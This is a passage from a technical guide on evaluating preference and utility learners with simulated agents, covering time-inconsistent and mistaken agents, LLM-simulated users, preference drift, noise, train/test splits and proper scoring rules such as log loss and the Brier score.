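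Testers should also build a second set of agents that break the learner's assumptions. These agents should have the same utilities and face the same problems as the first set, but differ in one way. They might choose at random one time in ten instead of following the logit rule, or refuse any flight above a certain price when the learner assumes that every drawback can be outweighed. If the score falls, the tester knows which assumption was responsible. Increasing the change gradually shows how large a departure the learner can tolerate. But testers can only break assumptions they have thought of, so a learner that passes may still fail with people.

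### Agents with false beliefs and inconsistent plans

Evans and colleagues provide ready-made agents for this second set. All of them use the logit rule, but they differ from the ideal agent in their beliefs or in how they value the future.

An agent with false beliefs has its own probability distribution over possible states of the world, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes things and uses to calculate expected utilities. It might walk towards a noodle shop that has closed, find out when it arrives, and settle for a vegetarian café nearby. A learner that assumes the agent knew about the closure would conclude that the agent wanted the café all along.

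A time-inconsistent agent discounts the future hyperbolically:

value = utility / (1 + k · delay), where k sets the strength of the discounting.

This formula can reverse an agent's preferences as time passes. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

The simulated agents come in two types. A Naive agent assumes that its future self will have the same preferences it has now. A Sophisticated agent correctly predicts that its preferences will change.

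Suppose k is 1, a donut has a utility of 4, and a meal at the vegetarian café has a utility of 10. The donut store is on the direct road to the café. At the start, the donut is 3 steps away and worth 4/4 = 1, while the café is 5 steps away and worth 10/6 = 1.67, so the Naive agent sets off for the café. When the agent reaches the door of the store, the donut has no delay and is worth 4, while the café is 2 steps away and worth 10/3 = 3.33, so the agent goes in and eats a donut.

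The Sophisticated agent sees this coming. It knows that the direct road will end in a donut, worth 1 from where it stands. If a detour around the store reaches the café in 7 steps, that is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so it takes the detour. (The model of Evans and colleagues also splits each meal into an immediate utility and a later one, so that some food is especially tempting up close.)

If the direct road is the only road, both agents eat a donut every day. A learner that ignores time inconsistency will infer that they prefer donuts, although the tester gave the café more than twice the utility. Its predictions will all be correct while the donut store stays where it is, but some will be wrong once the store is moved.

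Evans and colleagues give a less extreme example with three episodes, in which the same agent ends up at the donut store twice and at the café once. A learner that assumes the agent is time-consistent infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the trip to the café as random error, so its predictions of future choices become vague. Their own learner considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This probability rises if very noisy behaviour is assumed to be less likely from the start.

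They tested the learner by asking people to interpret the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single trip, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, people wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds matched the learner's top three. In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café.

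These experiments show that the learner's inferences from behaviour are much like those of human onlookers. Onlookers can be wrong, though, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work. Simulated agents can provide one because their true utilities are known. A tester can give these agents' choices to a learner that assumes consistent planning and compare its estimates with the true utilities. If the tester used the learner of Evans and colleagues instead, the agents and the learner would again share assumptions.

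### A larger synthetic domain

Most of these problems are tiny. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*, built a much larger one called Preference-based Planning. It simulates household activities in 50 scenes and has 290 preferences on three levels:

- 75 action-level preferences about details, such as how full to fill a cup;
- 135 option-level preferences about ways of doing a task, such as keeping fruit in the fridge or on the table;
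- 80 sequence-level preferences about the order of tasks, such as washing things before cooking.

The program makes each recording by assigning a preference to a scene, picking suitable objects, and having a scripted agent carry out the task. The benchmark has 5,000 test points drawn from 15,000 recordings. For each test point, a model typically receives three demonstrations of the same preference with different rooms or objects, then has to name the preference or produce the agent's actions in a new setting. Xu and colleagues score the actions by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted sequence into the correct one.

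The best results came from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, when it received the demonstrations as text instead of video:

| | Option level | Sequence level |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences named correctly | 86.27% | 68.42% |
| The same, without demonstrations | 73.87% | 9.42% |
| Average length of the correct action sequence | 15.80 | 35.87 |
| Edit distance, straight from demonstrations | 12.23 | 27.85 |
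| Edit distance, after naming the preference first | 2.23 | 16.45 |
| Edit distance, given the true preference | 0.12 | 12.29 |

The second row shows how to check whether predictions require any learning. Without demonstrations, the model saw only the test sequence but still identified nearly three quarters of the option-level preferences. A score of 86% at that level is therefore weak evidence of learning from past behaviour. The sequence level is the better test because performance there depended almost entirely on the demonstrations.

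The last row separates planning errors from learning errors. Even with the true preference, the model's sequence-level plans were about 12 edits away from the correct ones. A tester who looked only at the plans would wrongly attribute these errors to preference learning.

The benchmark's preferences are labels without numbers, which limits its use for utility learning. The scripted agent always keeps fruit in the fridge, however inconvenient that is, so the benchmark can test whether a model identifies the preference but not whether it estimates the preference's strength. Xu and colleagues also note that labels written by people may miss some of the subtlety of real preferences, and that the simulator can't reproduce all the variety of real homes.

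### Language models as simulated choosers

Other testers write a profile of the user's preferences and ask a language model to act on it. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) does this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model is instructed to treat the profile as complete and to express no strong preference about anything else. A second version of the simulated user deliberately contradicts its profile, to test how the learner handles misleading feedback. *TellOnce* (2026), which studies AI agents that learn from being corrected, uses three fixed profiles. The learner sees only what the simulated user says, not the profile.

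These agents can hold a conversation and respond to options nobody planned for, which a scripted agent can't do. But a written profile doesn't define a utility function. A profile that describes a traveller as liking cheap flights and disliking stops doesn't settle whether she would pay $80 to avoid a stop. The language model will choose anyway, using whatever it picked up in training. If a learner then estimates that avoiding a stop is worth $60 to her, there is no true value to compare with the estimate.

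The true choice probabilities are missing too, but the tester can estimate them by giving a language model the same choice a thousand times in separate conversations. Unlike a person, the model won't get bored or remember its earlier answers. This would give the choice frequency to within about 3 percentage points, but it wouldn't show that any single utility function produces the choices.

Some evidence suggests that the choices don't follow the profile closely. In *CustomerSim* (2026), simulated shoppers often accepted products that violated their stated preferences or even their dealbreakers. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) finds that changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk can also change which colour of phone case it picks. This is a serious problem for testing how a learner follows changing preferences, because a tester who changes one line of the profile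 may unknowingly change several preferences.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) compared simulated users with the people they were supposed to represent. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, received profiles of real participants and tried to rank four AI models as each participant would. Averaged over all participants, its rankings were close to the human ones. But it picked an individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time when it read that person's own conversations, and 32.3% when it held the conversations itself. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings agreed with their stated favourite 68.8% of the time.

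A simulated agent for testing a utility learner doesn't have to resemble a particular person, so these low figures matter less here than they would for market research. Position bias, which Kirk and colleagues found in their simulated users, matters more. When these users held the conversations themselves, they ranked the model shown first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the one shown last in 7.2%. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. No profile mentions a preference for the first option, yet this bias has a large effect on the choices in the learner's data. Shuffling the options prevents the bias from being attributed to a particular option, but it still adds an unknown amount of noise.

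If the test needs conversation, it is probably safest to have a program with numerical utilities make each choice and to use the language model only to put that choice into words. The tester then still has the true utilities and probabilities, and only has to check that the wording matches the choice.

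## Making preferences or problems change, once or gradually

A known agent can start choosing differently because its utilities have changed or because its problem has, and a slip can look like either. The tester controls all of this with a rule that sets the utilities, the problem and the chance of a slip at every decision. Take the agent that weights two attributes 2 and 1 and follows the logit rule with β = 1, and let w_t be its weights at decision t. These are three possible rules for a run of 100 decisions:

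- Single change: w_t = (2, 1) for t < 51, and (1, 2) from then on.
- Repeated change: the weights swap after every 25 decisions.
- One-way drift: w_t = (2 − t/100, 1 + t/100), so the weights move in equal steps.

| Decision | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single change | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Repeated change | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| One-way drift | (1.75, 1.25) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.75) | (1, 2) |
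| Probability of (1, 0) over (0, 1) under one-way drift | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

### Single and repeated changes

Simulating a single change requires choosing when it happens and what the new preferences or problems will be. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) studies how to train language models on preference data that has gone out of date. It spreads its data over 100 time steps and puts the change at step 51, 66 or 81. When the change comes at step 81, about 80% of the data reflects preferences that no longer hold.

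An agent's new utilities can be close to its old ones or unrelated to them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates agents whose preferences change after 10, 20 or 30 steps. Some end up caring about a single feature picked at random, and others switch to a random new preference. In a milder version, agents also end up caring about one feature but keep more of their old preferences, and the learners' accuracy fell less when the change happened.

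When an agent's utilities change repeatedly, it matters whether old ones return. Concept drift is the machine learning term for a change over time in the process that produces the data. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) give the example of someone who uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work. If an agent alternates like this, a learner that stored its earlier estimate can reuse it, while one that discarded the old data has to start again after every switch. Storing the old estimate doesn't help if the agent gets new random weights each time. A test that only alternates between the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) will therefore favour learners that store earlier estimates.

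Webb and colleagues also describe a "blip", a short spell under different rules, such as an online shop's sales on the day of a big promotion. For a known agent, this could be five decisions with weights (1, 2) followed by a return to (2, 1). A learner that adapts quickly may do worse on a blip than one that doesn't adapt at all, because the agent has changed back by the time the learner catches up.

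### Gradual change

One-way drift is the easiest kind to program, but the path matters as well as the end points. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, the simulated preferences rotate. For each pair of weights, the rule is

w_t = (cos θ_t, sin θ_t), where θ_t = 90° × (t − 33)/33 for t from 34 to 66,

with fixed weights before and after. The pair goes from (1, 0) through (0.87, 0.50) at step 44 and (0.50, 0.87) at step 55 to (0, 1). A straight line between the same end points would pass through (0.5, 0.5), where the weights are about 29% shorter. Under the logit rule, shorter weights have the same effect as a smaller β, so the agent would become noisier in the middle of the change and then recover. Rotation avoids this. In the running example the straight line shortens the weights by only 5%, which hardly matters.

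A more extreme case is *PEARL* (2026), which tests a method for learning users' preferences when some users change. Its rule mixes each user's original rewards r with inverted ones:

r_e = (1 − α_e) · r + α_e · (r_max + r_min − r), where α_e = min(1, e/3) and e counts the rounds of the experiment.

The drift multiplies the difference in reward between any two options by 1 − 2α_e. This factor is 1/3 in round 1, −1/3 in round 2 and −1 from round 3 on, so every ranking reverses between rounds 1 and 2. Although the drift is called gradual, the choices of an agent that always takes the best option would change only once.

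The weights can also wander. In unbounded random drift, each weight takes a random step between decisions: w_{t+1} = w_t + e_t, where e_t is the step. In drift within bounds, the rule is the same except that no weight may go further than a set distance from its starting value. Suppose the first weight starts at 2, moves up or down by 0.1 on the toss of a coin, and in the bounded version ignores any step that would take it more than 0.2 from its start:

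| Coin toss | Start | Up | Up | Up | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Within 0.2 of the start | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Under bounded drift, the utilities stay near their starting values, so old choices remain useful and a learner that averages over the whole record can do well. Unbounded drift makes old choices less and less useful. It also makes the agent's choices easier to predict for a reason unrelated to learning, because the weights tend to grow. If both weights take steps of 0.1, their typical (root mean square) length grows from 2.24 to 5 over 1,000 decisions, which makes the agent more than twice as consistent. Rescaling the weights to a constant length after each step would prevent this.

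*PEARL* leaves out endless drift at a constant rate, arguing that people's preferences change quickly for a while and then settle. That seems right for someone who has just moved house, but less obviously so for someone who follows fashion. Endless drift is still a useful stress test, but measuring how long a learner takes to recover requires preferences to stay settled for a while after they change.

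Testers should also decide whether the utilities slide or alternate. An alternating agent has only two sets of weights, and uses the new set more and more often. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) call this "gradual" and call sliding "incremental", while Webb and colleagues call alternation "probabilistic". The two kinds of agent choose differently when one option is a compromise. Suppose the options are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.9, 1.9), and the agent always takes the best. It takes the first with weights (2, 1) and the second with weights (1, 2), so an agent that alternates between these weights never takes the compromise. The agent whose weights slide takes the compromise from decision 11 to decision 89.

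Whatever rule changes the preferences, it is worth printing the utilities at a few dates before running anything, to check for mistakes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* also has a gradual change from rewarding helpful answers to rewarding safe ones, but the published formula apparently swaps the two shares. If a program followed it literally, the reward would jump to safety at step 33, drift back towards helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66.

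### Noise

To simulate noise, the program keeps the weights at (2, 1) throughout, but with a small probability ε it replaces the agent's choice with a random option or records it wrongly. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) doesn't count such one-off deviations as drift.

An agent that follows the logit rule already makes mistakes, but mostly between options it values about equally. Added noise also causes mistakes in easy choices. When the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it takes the worse option 26.9% of the time, and noise with ε = 0.05 raises this only to 28.0%. When it chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4), the same noise raises the rate from 1.8% to 4.2%. A test of how learners handle noise therefore needs some easy decisions, or the noise will be hard to detect.

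### Measuring the size of a change

The obvious measure of a change is the distance between the old and new weights. *Right Now, Wrong Then* adds up these distances from step to step and calls an upper limit on the total the "variation budget". Webb and colleagues distinguish this total, the path length, from the magnitude, which compares only the start and the end. For one-way drift from (2, 1) to (1, 2), both are 1.41. Over 100 decisions, unbounded drift with steps of 0.1 in each weight also has a typical magnitude of 1.41, but its path is ten times as long.

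The tester can measure how much the agent's behaviour changes, which neither number shows, by solving every decision with both sets of weights and finding the share whose best option changes. For pairs of options whose differences on the two attributes are independent and follow the same bell curve, this share is the angle between the old and new weights divided by 180°. The next table compares these random pairs with a set of close pairs, (1, 0) against (0, y), with y spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.1.

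| New weights, starting from (2, 1) | Distance | Best option changes, random pairs | Best option changes, close pairs | Average change in choice probability, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2.24 | 0% | 0% | 0.01 |
| (1, 2) | 1.41 | 20% | 50% | 0.45 |
| (1.8, 1) | 0.20 | 1% | 50% | 0.05 |

The largest change in the weights doubles both of them, so every best option stays the same. The smallest changes the best option in half of the decisions if the options in every decision are nearly equal in utility. By the same calculation, an agent that drops its second attribute reverses its choice in about 15% of random pairs, and an agent that drops its first does so in about 35%, so the result can depend heavily on which attribute a simulated agent keeps.

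The last column shows how little a change in preferences can affect a noisy agent's choices. Moving to (1.8, 1) changes the best option in half of the close pairs, but an agent with β = 1 was nearly indifferent before and still is, so its choices look almost the same. Webb and colleagues make a related objection to an older measure of drift, the proportion of cases whose correct label changes. It assumes that each case has only one correct label, so they compare probability distributions instead. For an agent that follows the logit rule, it makes sense to report both the share of best options that change and the average change in choice probability.

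In one experiment, *Right Now, Wrong Then* replaces one automated judge of chatbot answers with another and varies the share of training examples on which the two disagree from 50% to 100%. This lets a tester vary how many choices change separately from when they change.

### Telling a change from noise

Suppose the agent has usually picked (1, 0) over (0, 1), and now picks (0, 1). If its preferences have changed once or are drifting in one direction, the learner should give less weight to old choices or discard them. If the new choice was noise, the learner should keep the old choices and give little weight to the new one.

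Both mistakes make the learner's predictions less accurate. A learner that ignores a real change keeps assigning a probability of 0.269 to the option the agent now takes 73% of the time. If a learner estimates the probability from the frequency in 50 past choices between this pair, and reacts to a slip by discarding all but the last five, the standard error of its estimate rises from about 0.06 to 0.20.

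A single choice is weak evidence of whether the agent's preferences have changed. The agent is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose (0, 1) under the new weights (1, 2) as under the old weights (2, 1), so each such choice multiplies the odds of a change by 2.7, and each choice of (1, 0) divides them by 2.7. A learner that knows both sets of weights and starts with a 1% probability that a change has just happened needs to see five more choices of (0, 1) than of (1, 0) before a change becomes the likelier explanation. If the agent has changed, this takes about 11 decisions on average. A learner that also has to infer the new weights will need longer.

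Drift is even harder to see at first. Over its first 20 choices between these options, the drifting agent takes (1, 0) 13.7 times on average, while an agent that never changes takes it 14.6 times, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 2. *Learning under Concept Drift* makes a similar point about alternating agents, whose first few choices from the new set are easy to mistake for random noise.

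A learner would benefit, as people do, from knowing what kind of environment it is in. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, had people place a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon. In one condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed except when it occasionally turned to a new random position. In the other, its aim drifted slowly and an occasional ball landed at a random spot. After a very surprising ball, people moved the shield a lot in the first condition and little in the second, in line with a model of near-optimal learning. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports the same pattern, which was stronger in the people who predicted best.

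Nassar and colleagues' participants had practised with the cannon visible, so they knew roughly what a surprise meant. A tester should decide whether to give the learner similar help. If every agent in a test changes once and never chooses by mistake, a learner that treats every surprise as a change will score very well. The test is fairer if it mixes changing agents with noisy ones and the learner isn't told which is which. The tester can also pair each changing agent with a copy that faces the same options and random draws but never changes, so any difference between their choices must come from the change.

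### Changing the problem instead

A problem change, in which the utilities stay fixed, can also be sudden or gradual. The friend with the umbrella takes it whenever the chance of rain is above 0.25. If the tester lowers the chance from 0.3 to 0.2 on day 51, she stops taking it that day. If the chance is instead 0.3 − t/1000 on day t, the problem changes gradually, but her behaviour still changes suddenly on day 51, when the chance first drops below 0.25.

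An observer who sees only her choices might conclude that her tastes had changed. Webb and colleagues distinguish a change in the cases that come up from a change in the right answer for each case. In utility learning, a change in the right answer would normally mean new preferences, but an unrecorded fall in the chance of rain looks the same. For a fair test, the learner's record has to include the new probabilities and options.

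When the problem changes but the agent's preferences don't, the learner should trust both the old choices and the new ones, keep its utilities and solve the new problem. This differs from the right response to a preference change or to noise. A problem change therefore tests whether the learner can apply fixed utilities to a new situation, rather than whether it can track changing preferences.

One large alteration can miss errors that a series of small ones finds. Suppose the learner has all of the friend's utilities right except that it gives 0.75 instead of 0.8 to carrying the umbrella on a dry day:

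| Chance of rain | What she does | What the learner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Takes it | Takes it |
| 0.28 | Takes it | Leaves it |
| 0.26 | Takes it | Leaves it |
| 0.20 | Leaves it | Leaves it |

When the chance drops once from 0.30 to 0.20, every prediction is correct. When it falls by 0.001 a day instead, the learner predicts that she will stop on day 6, and its predictions are wrong for about 45 days.

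Options can also change all at once or gradually. The tester could add (1, 1) to a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one step, or add a second copy of (1, 0) and slowly raise its second attribute from 0 to 1.

### The altered maze

The best-known problem change in this field is probably the maze in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). A simulated agent with a known reward goes around the left side of a wall to reach a goal, and a learning algorithm infers a reward function from its behavior. The experimenters then move the wall so that the only way through is on the right, and train a new policy on the inferred reward. If the inferred reward is for reaching the goal, the new policy should find the new route.

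Most of the learners failed because their rewards encouraged the policy to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. Only one version of AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, reached the goal consistently. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the agent and a second network to tell the two apart, then derives a reward from the second network. In the successful version, the reward could depend only on the agent's location, not on its actions.

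This restriction matters because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding a bonus to the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ gives

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor.

Along a route, each +γΦ(s′) cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) of the next step. Over a long enough run, only the −Φ of the starting state remains. This term is the same for every route, so the best route doesn't change, and a learner trained on one maze can't distinguish r from r̂. But if the learner attaches the bonus to actions, such as turning left at the start, the bonus for turning left stays the same when the wall moves, even though turning left now leads somewhere else. The cancellation then fails, and the policy may lead toward the wall. Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy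 as the true reward for every way the environment might respond to actions, within a given set. Moving a wall tests this for one more way the environment might respond.

They also changed the agent's body, shrinking and disabling the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. A new policy trained on the restricted AIRL reward then scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the original ant by GAIL, an imitation method, scored −58.8. GAIL had beaten restricted AIRL on the unaltered ant, by 1,358.7 to 1,089.3, so a test without the change would have ranked GAIL higher.

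Restricting the learned reward to places suited these tasks because the agent's preferences also depended only on place. Fu and colleagues' proof that this restriction gives a disentangled reward assumes that the true reward, too, depends only on the state. The restricted learner couldn't represent the preferences of an agent that disliked turning left wherever it was.

A low score in an altered maze can also come from poor planning. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the experiment and added harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. The results depended heavily on the training algorithms used to extract the reward and to train the new policy. The best combination came close to a policy trained on the true reward in every test. Other combinations did much worse, though all used AIRL. Experimenters therefore need to compare the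 new policy with one trained on the true reward using the same algorithm.

Some altered mazes test how well the old policy works after the change, not whether the learned reward is right. *oIRL* (2020) moves the gap in a row of lava from the middle to the right-hand end, but reuses the old policy instead of training a new one. A learner could therefore have the right reward and still fail.

Even Fu and colleagues' maze experiment measures how well the new policy does at the task, not whether it predicts what the original agent would do. If two routes around a wall are equally good and the agent always takes the same one, a policy that takes the other would score just as well but mispredict the agent. With a known agent, the tester can easily fix this by putting the agent in the altered maze too, recording which way it goes, and comparing its choices with the learner's predicted probabilities.

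## Holding out decisions and scoring the predictions

To score a learner's predictions, a tester has to withhold some of the agent's decisions from the learner, and the choice of which decisions to withhold determines what the score measures. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package that looks for test information leaking into training, is based on the rule that an evaluation is meaningful only if the split between training and test data matches the task the model is meant for. A learner meant to predict an agent's next decision needs a different split from one meant to predict the decisions of agents it has never observed.

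### Decisions, situations and agents

In the simplest split, the tester randomly sets aside 20 of an agent's 100 decisions, gives the learner the other 80, and scores its predictions of the 20. This works well if the agent's utilities never change and the options are new each time.

A random split works less well if the options repeat. Suppose the agent faces only ten different choices, ten times each. After a random split, a typical held-out decision has eight copies in the training data. A table of how often the agent took each option in each choice would then predict well without containing any utilities. If the tester instead holds out every decision from two of the ten choices, the table has no entry for them, but a learner with a utility function can still predict them. Near copies cause the same problem. If the training data include a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a held-out choice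 between (1, 0) and (0, 1.01) is hardly new.

Held-out situations can also lie at the edge of what the learner has seen. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, use a survey in which 2,147 people each made six choices among vaccines. The models had to predict the sixth choice from the other five. Its options were the same for everyone, with long waits for the free vaccines and high fees for the paid ones. People chose free vaccines 72% of the time in the sixth choice and 62% of the time in the other five. Because everyone faced the same options, this hold-out mostly tested whether a model got the overall shares right, and was a weak test of whether it captured how people differ in their response to waits and fees. Using several held-out situations would test this better.

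When a learner pools the choices of many agents, the tester should hold out whole agents. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) does this with two travel datasets. It assigns 70% of the people or households to training and 15% each to validation and testing, so that nobody's choices appear in more than one part.

The tester must then decide whether to give the learner a held-out agent's earlier choices. In an example by Hess and van Cranenburgh, half of all people choose the first of two options with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Without any earlier choices from a person, the best prediction is a 0.5 probability of the first option, with a log loss of 0.693. If the person takes the first option, the predicted probability of taking it again rises to 0.82, and the expected log loss falls to 0.471. A predictor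 given the person's true probability would average 0.325.

The ranking of two learners can depend on whether the test uses new people or later choices by people already observed. Hess and van Cranenburgh compared models on the trips of 373 people, recorded by a phone app. A simple model gave everyone the same weights, and a mixture model let the weights vary from person to person. The mixture fitted the training data far better. But for people outside that data, it gave the means of transport they chose an average probability of only 0.739, against 0.778 for the simple model, and its log loss was also worse. When the forecasts could use a person's own earlier trips, the mixture predicted better. More than 90% of its advantage in fit came from accounting for the similarity among each person's choices, which doesn't help predict a single choice by a stranger.

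They also simulated twenty sets of travellers with stable weights of the kind the mixture assumes. For new people in these simulations, the mixture predicted about as well as the simple model, but in the matching part of the real data it was 3.3 percentage points behind. A test on simulated agents that shared the mixture's assumptions would not have revealed this weakness.

### Keeping the decisions in order

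When an agent's preferences change, a random split trains the learner on some choices made later than the ones it has to predict, and those later choices can reflect preferences the agent didn't yet have. For example, if the agent whose weights switch from (2, 1) to (1, 2) at decision 51 chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in all 100 of its decisions, it takes the first option with probability 0.731 before the switch and 0.269 afterwards.

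If the tester trains a learner on the first 50 decisions and scores it on the rest, a learner that has correctly estimated the probability as 0.731 will have an expected log loss of 1.044. No learner could do much better without some hint that a switch was coming. With a random split, the training data contain about as many decisions from after the switch as from before it. A learner that ignores the order will predict about 0.5 throughout, which gives a loss of 0.693. A learner that uses the position of each decision can find the switch in the training data and predict almost as well as possible on both sides of it, with a loss not far above 0.58. This low loss doesn't show that the learner can follow a change as it happens, because it was trained on decisions from after the switch.

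This leak is easy to overlook because nothing in the description of the options comes from the future. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a similar case with models that predict how soon programmers will delete a line of code, using only inputs known when the line was written. The models' concordance, the share of pairs they put in the right order, was 0.83 when the data was split by file, about 0.75 when lines added together were kept on the same side of the split, and 0.72 when the models had to predict forward in time. Guessing gives 0.5. Lines written together tend to be deleted together, so the training data partly revealed when a test line would be deleted. An agent's choices from the same week are related in much the same way.

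*On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) finds two leaks in random splits of repeated observations. The training data includes later periods and other observations of the people or firms in the test set. Splitting by time fixes only the leak from later periods, so a test that involves both new agents and changing preferences has to hold out both agents and later periods.

Information can also leak from the test decisions when the tester prepares the data or tunes the model. For example, a tester might rescale the attributes using their average over the whole record, or choose how fast a learner forgets by trying several speeds on the test decisions. Hess and van Cranenburgh disclose a small leak of this kind, since they used everyone's data to choose the number of classes in some of their models. With simulated agents, the tester can easily avoid this by generating a separate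 set of agents for tuning.

Random splits are appropriate for filling gaps in an old record, because later decisions are then legitimate evidence about earlier ones.

The result from a single cut-off date depends on where the cut-off falls. If the preferences switch at decision 51, every learner fails when training stops at decision 50, but a learner trained through decision 80 has had 30 decisions to adjust. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* recommends using several cut-offs and reporting the spread of the results.

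The tester can also use every decision as a cut-off. The learner predicts decision 1, updates on the agent's actual choice, predicts decision 2, and so on. Dawid, in *Prequential Analysis*, calls this approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Each forecast uses only earlier decisions, whereas in cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, two decisions can each help to predict the other.

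*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes variants of prequential evaluation that predict a block of observations at a time, discard the oldest blocks as new ones arrive, or leave a gap between training and test blocks. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that prequential scores look worse than hold-out scores because they include the errors a learner makes when it has very little data. A tester can reduce this effect by averaging over only the most recent decisions or by giving older scores progressively less weight.

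If a Bayesian learner's model assumes stable preferences, its prequential total equals the negative log of the probability it gives the whole record. For example, if the learner whose prior makes every probability of choosing (1, 0) equally likely sees the agent choose (1, 0) five times in a row, it gives those choices probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. These multiply to 1/6, so the log losses add up to ln 6, or 1.79. Calculating the learner's probability for the whole record in one step also gives 1/6. Hess and van Cranenburgh prove this equality for mixture models in general. So when such a learner maximises the probability of a person's whole record, it is already training to predict each choice from the earlier ones.

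With simulated agents, unlike people, the tester can also stop the run at any point, present the agent with a thousand extra decisions under its current utilities, and score the learner's predictions of them without using them for training. Testing on these decisions doesn't reduce the training data. The agent doesn't even have to choose, since the tester can calculate the probability that it would pick each option.

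### Log loss and the Brier score

The log loss, −ln q, uses only the probability q that the learner gave to the chosen option. The Brier score instead adds up squared errors over all the options:

Brier score = Σ (q(a) − y(a))², where y(a) is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. With two options, some authors count only one of the two squared errors in the Brier score, as the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) does, which halves every score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

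*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

For two options this takes only a line or two to check. If the true probability of the first option is p and the learner reports q, the expected log loss is

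−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The loss rises on either side of that point, so it is the minimum. The expected Brier score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the learner, and the second is zero only when q = p. With more options, the extra expected log loss from reporting q instead of p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), which is also zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

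Some natural-looking scores fail this test. One is the average probability that the learner gave to the chosen option. For the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a learner that reports the true probability of 0.731 has an expected score of 0.607, while one that gives the first option a probability of 1 has an expected score of 0.731. Gneiting and Raftery show that the corresponding score for continuous quantities, which they call the linear score, is also improper. The average probabilities that Hess and van Cranenburgh report are easy to understand, but they should be read together with the log loss that the paper also gives.

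The next table compares three learners that have the agent's true weights, (2, 1), but assume different values of the consistency parameter β. The agent's true β is 1.

| Assumed β | Predicted probability of (1, 0) | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 73.1% | 0.671 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 73.1% | 0.582 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 73.1% | 1.35 | 0.531 |

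Every learner gives (1, 0) the higher probability, so they all have the same accuracy. The log loss and the Brier score both rank the learner with the correct probability first and the overconfident one last, but the log loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily. When the agent takes (0, 1), the learner that gave (1, 0) a probability of 0.993 has a log loss of about 5, while its Brier score can't exceed 2.

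Gneiting and Raftery relate this difference to decisions based on predictions. Suppose a shop should stock the first option only if the agent's probability of choosing it exceeds a threshold c. A proper score for two options is in effect a weighted average of the losses from wrong stocking decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log loss weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. The log loss is therefore better when it matters whether an unlikely choice has a probability of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. When that distinction doesn't matter, the Brier score has the advantage that a few surprising choices dominate it less easily.

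### Accuracy and lost expected utility

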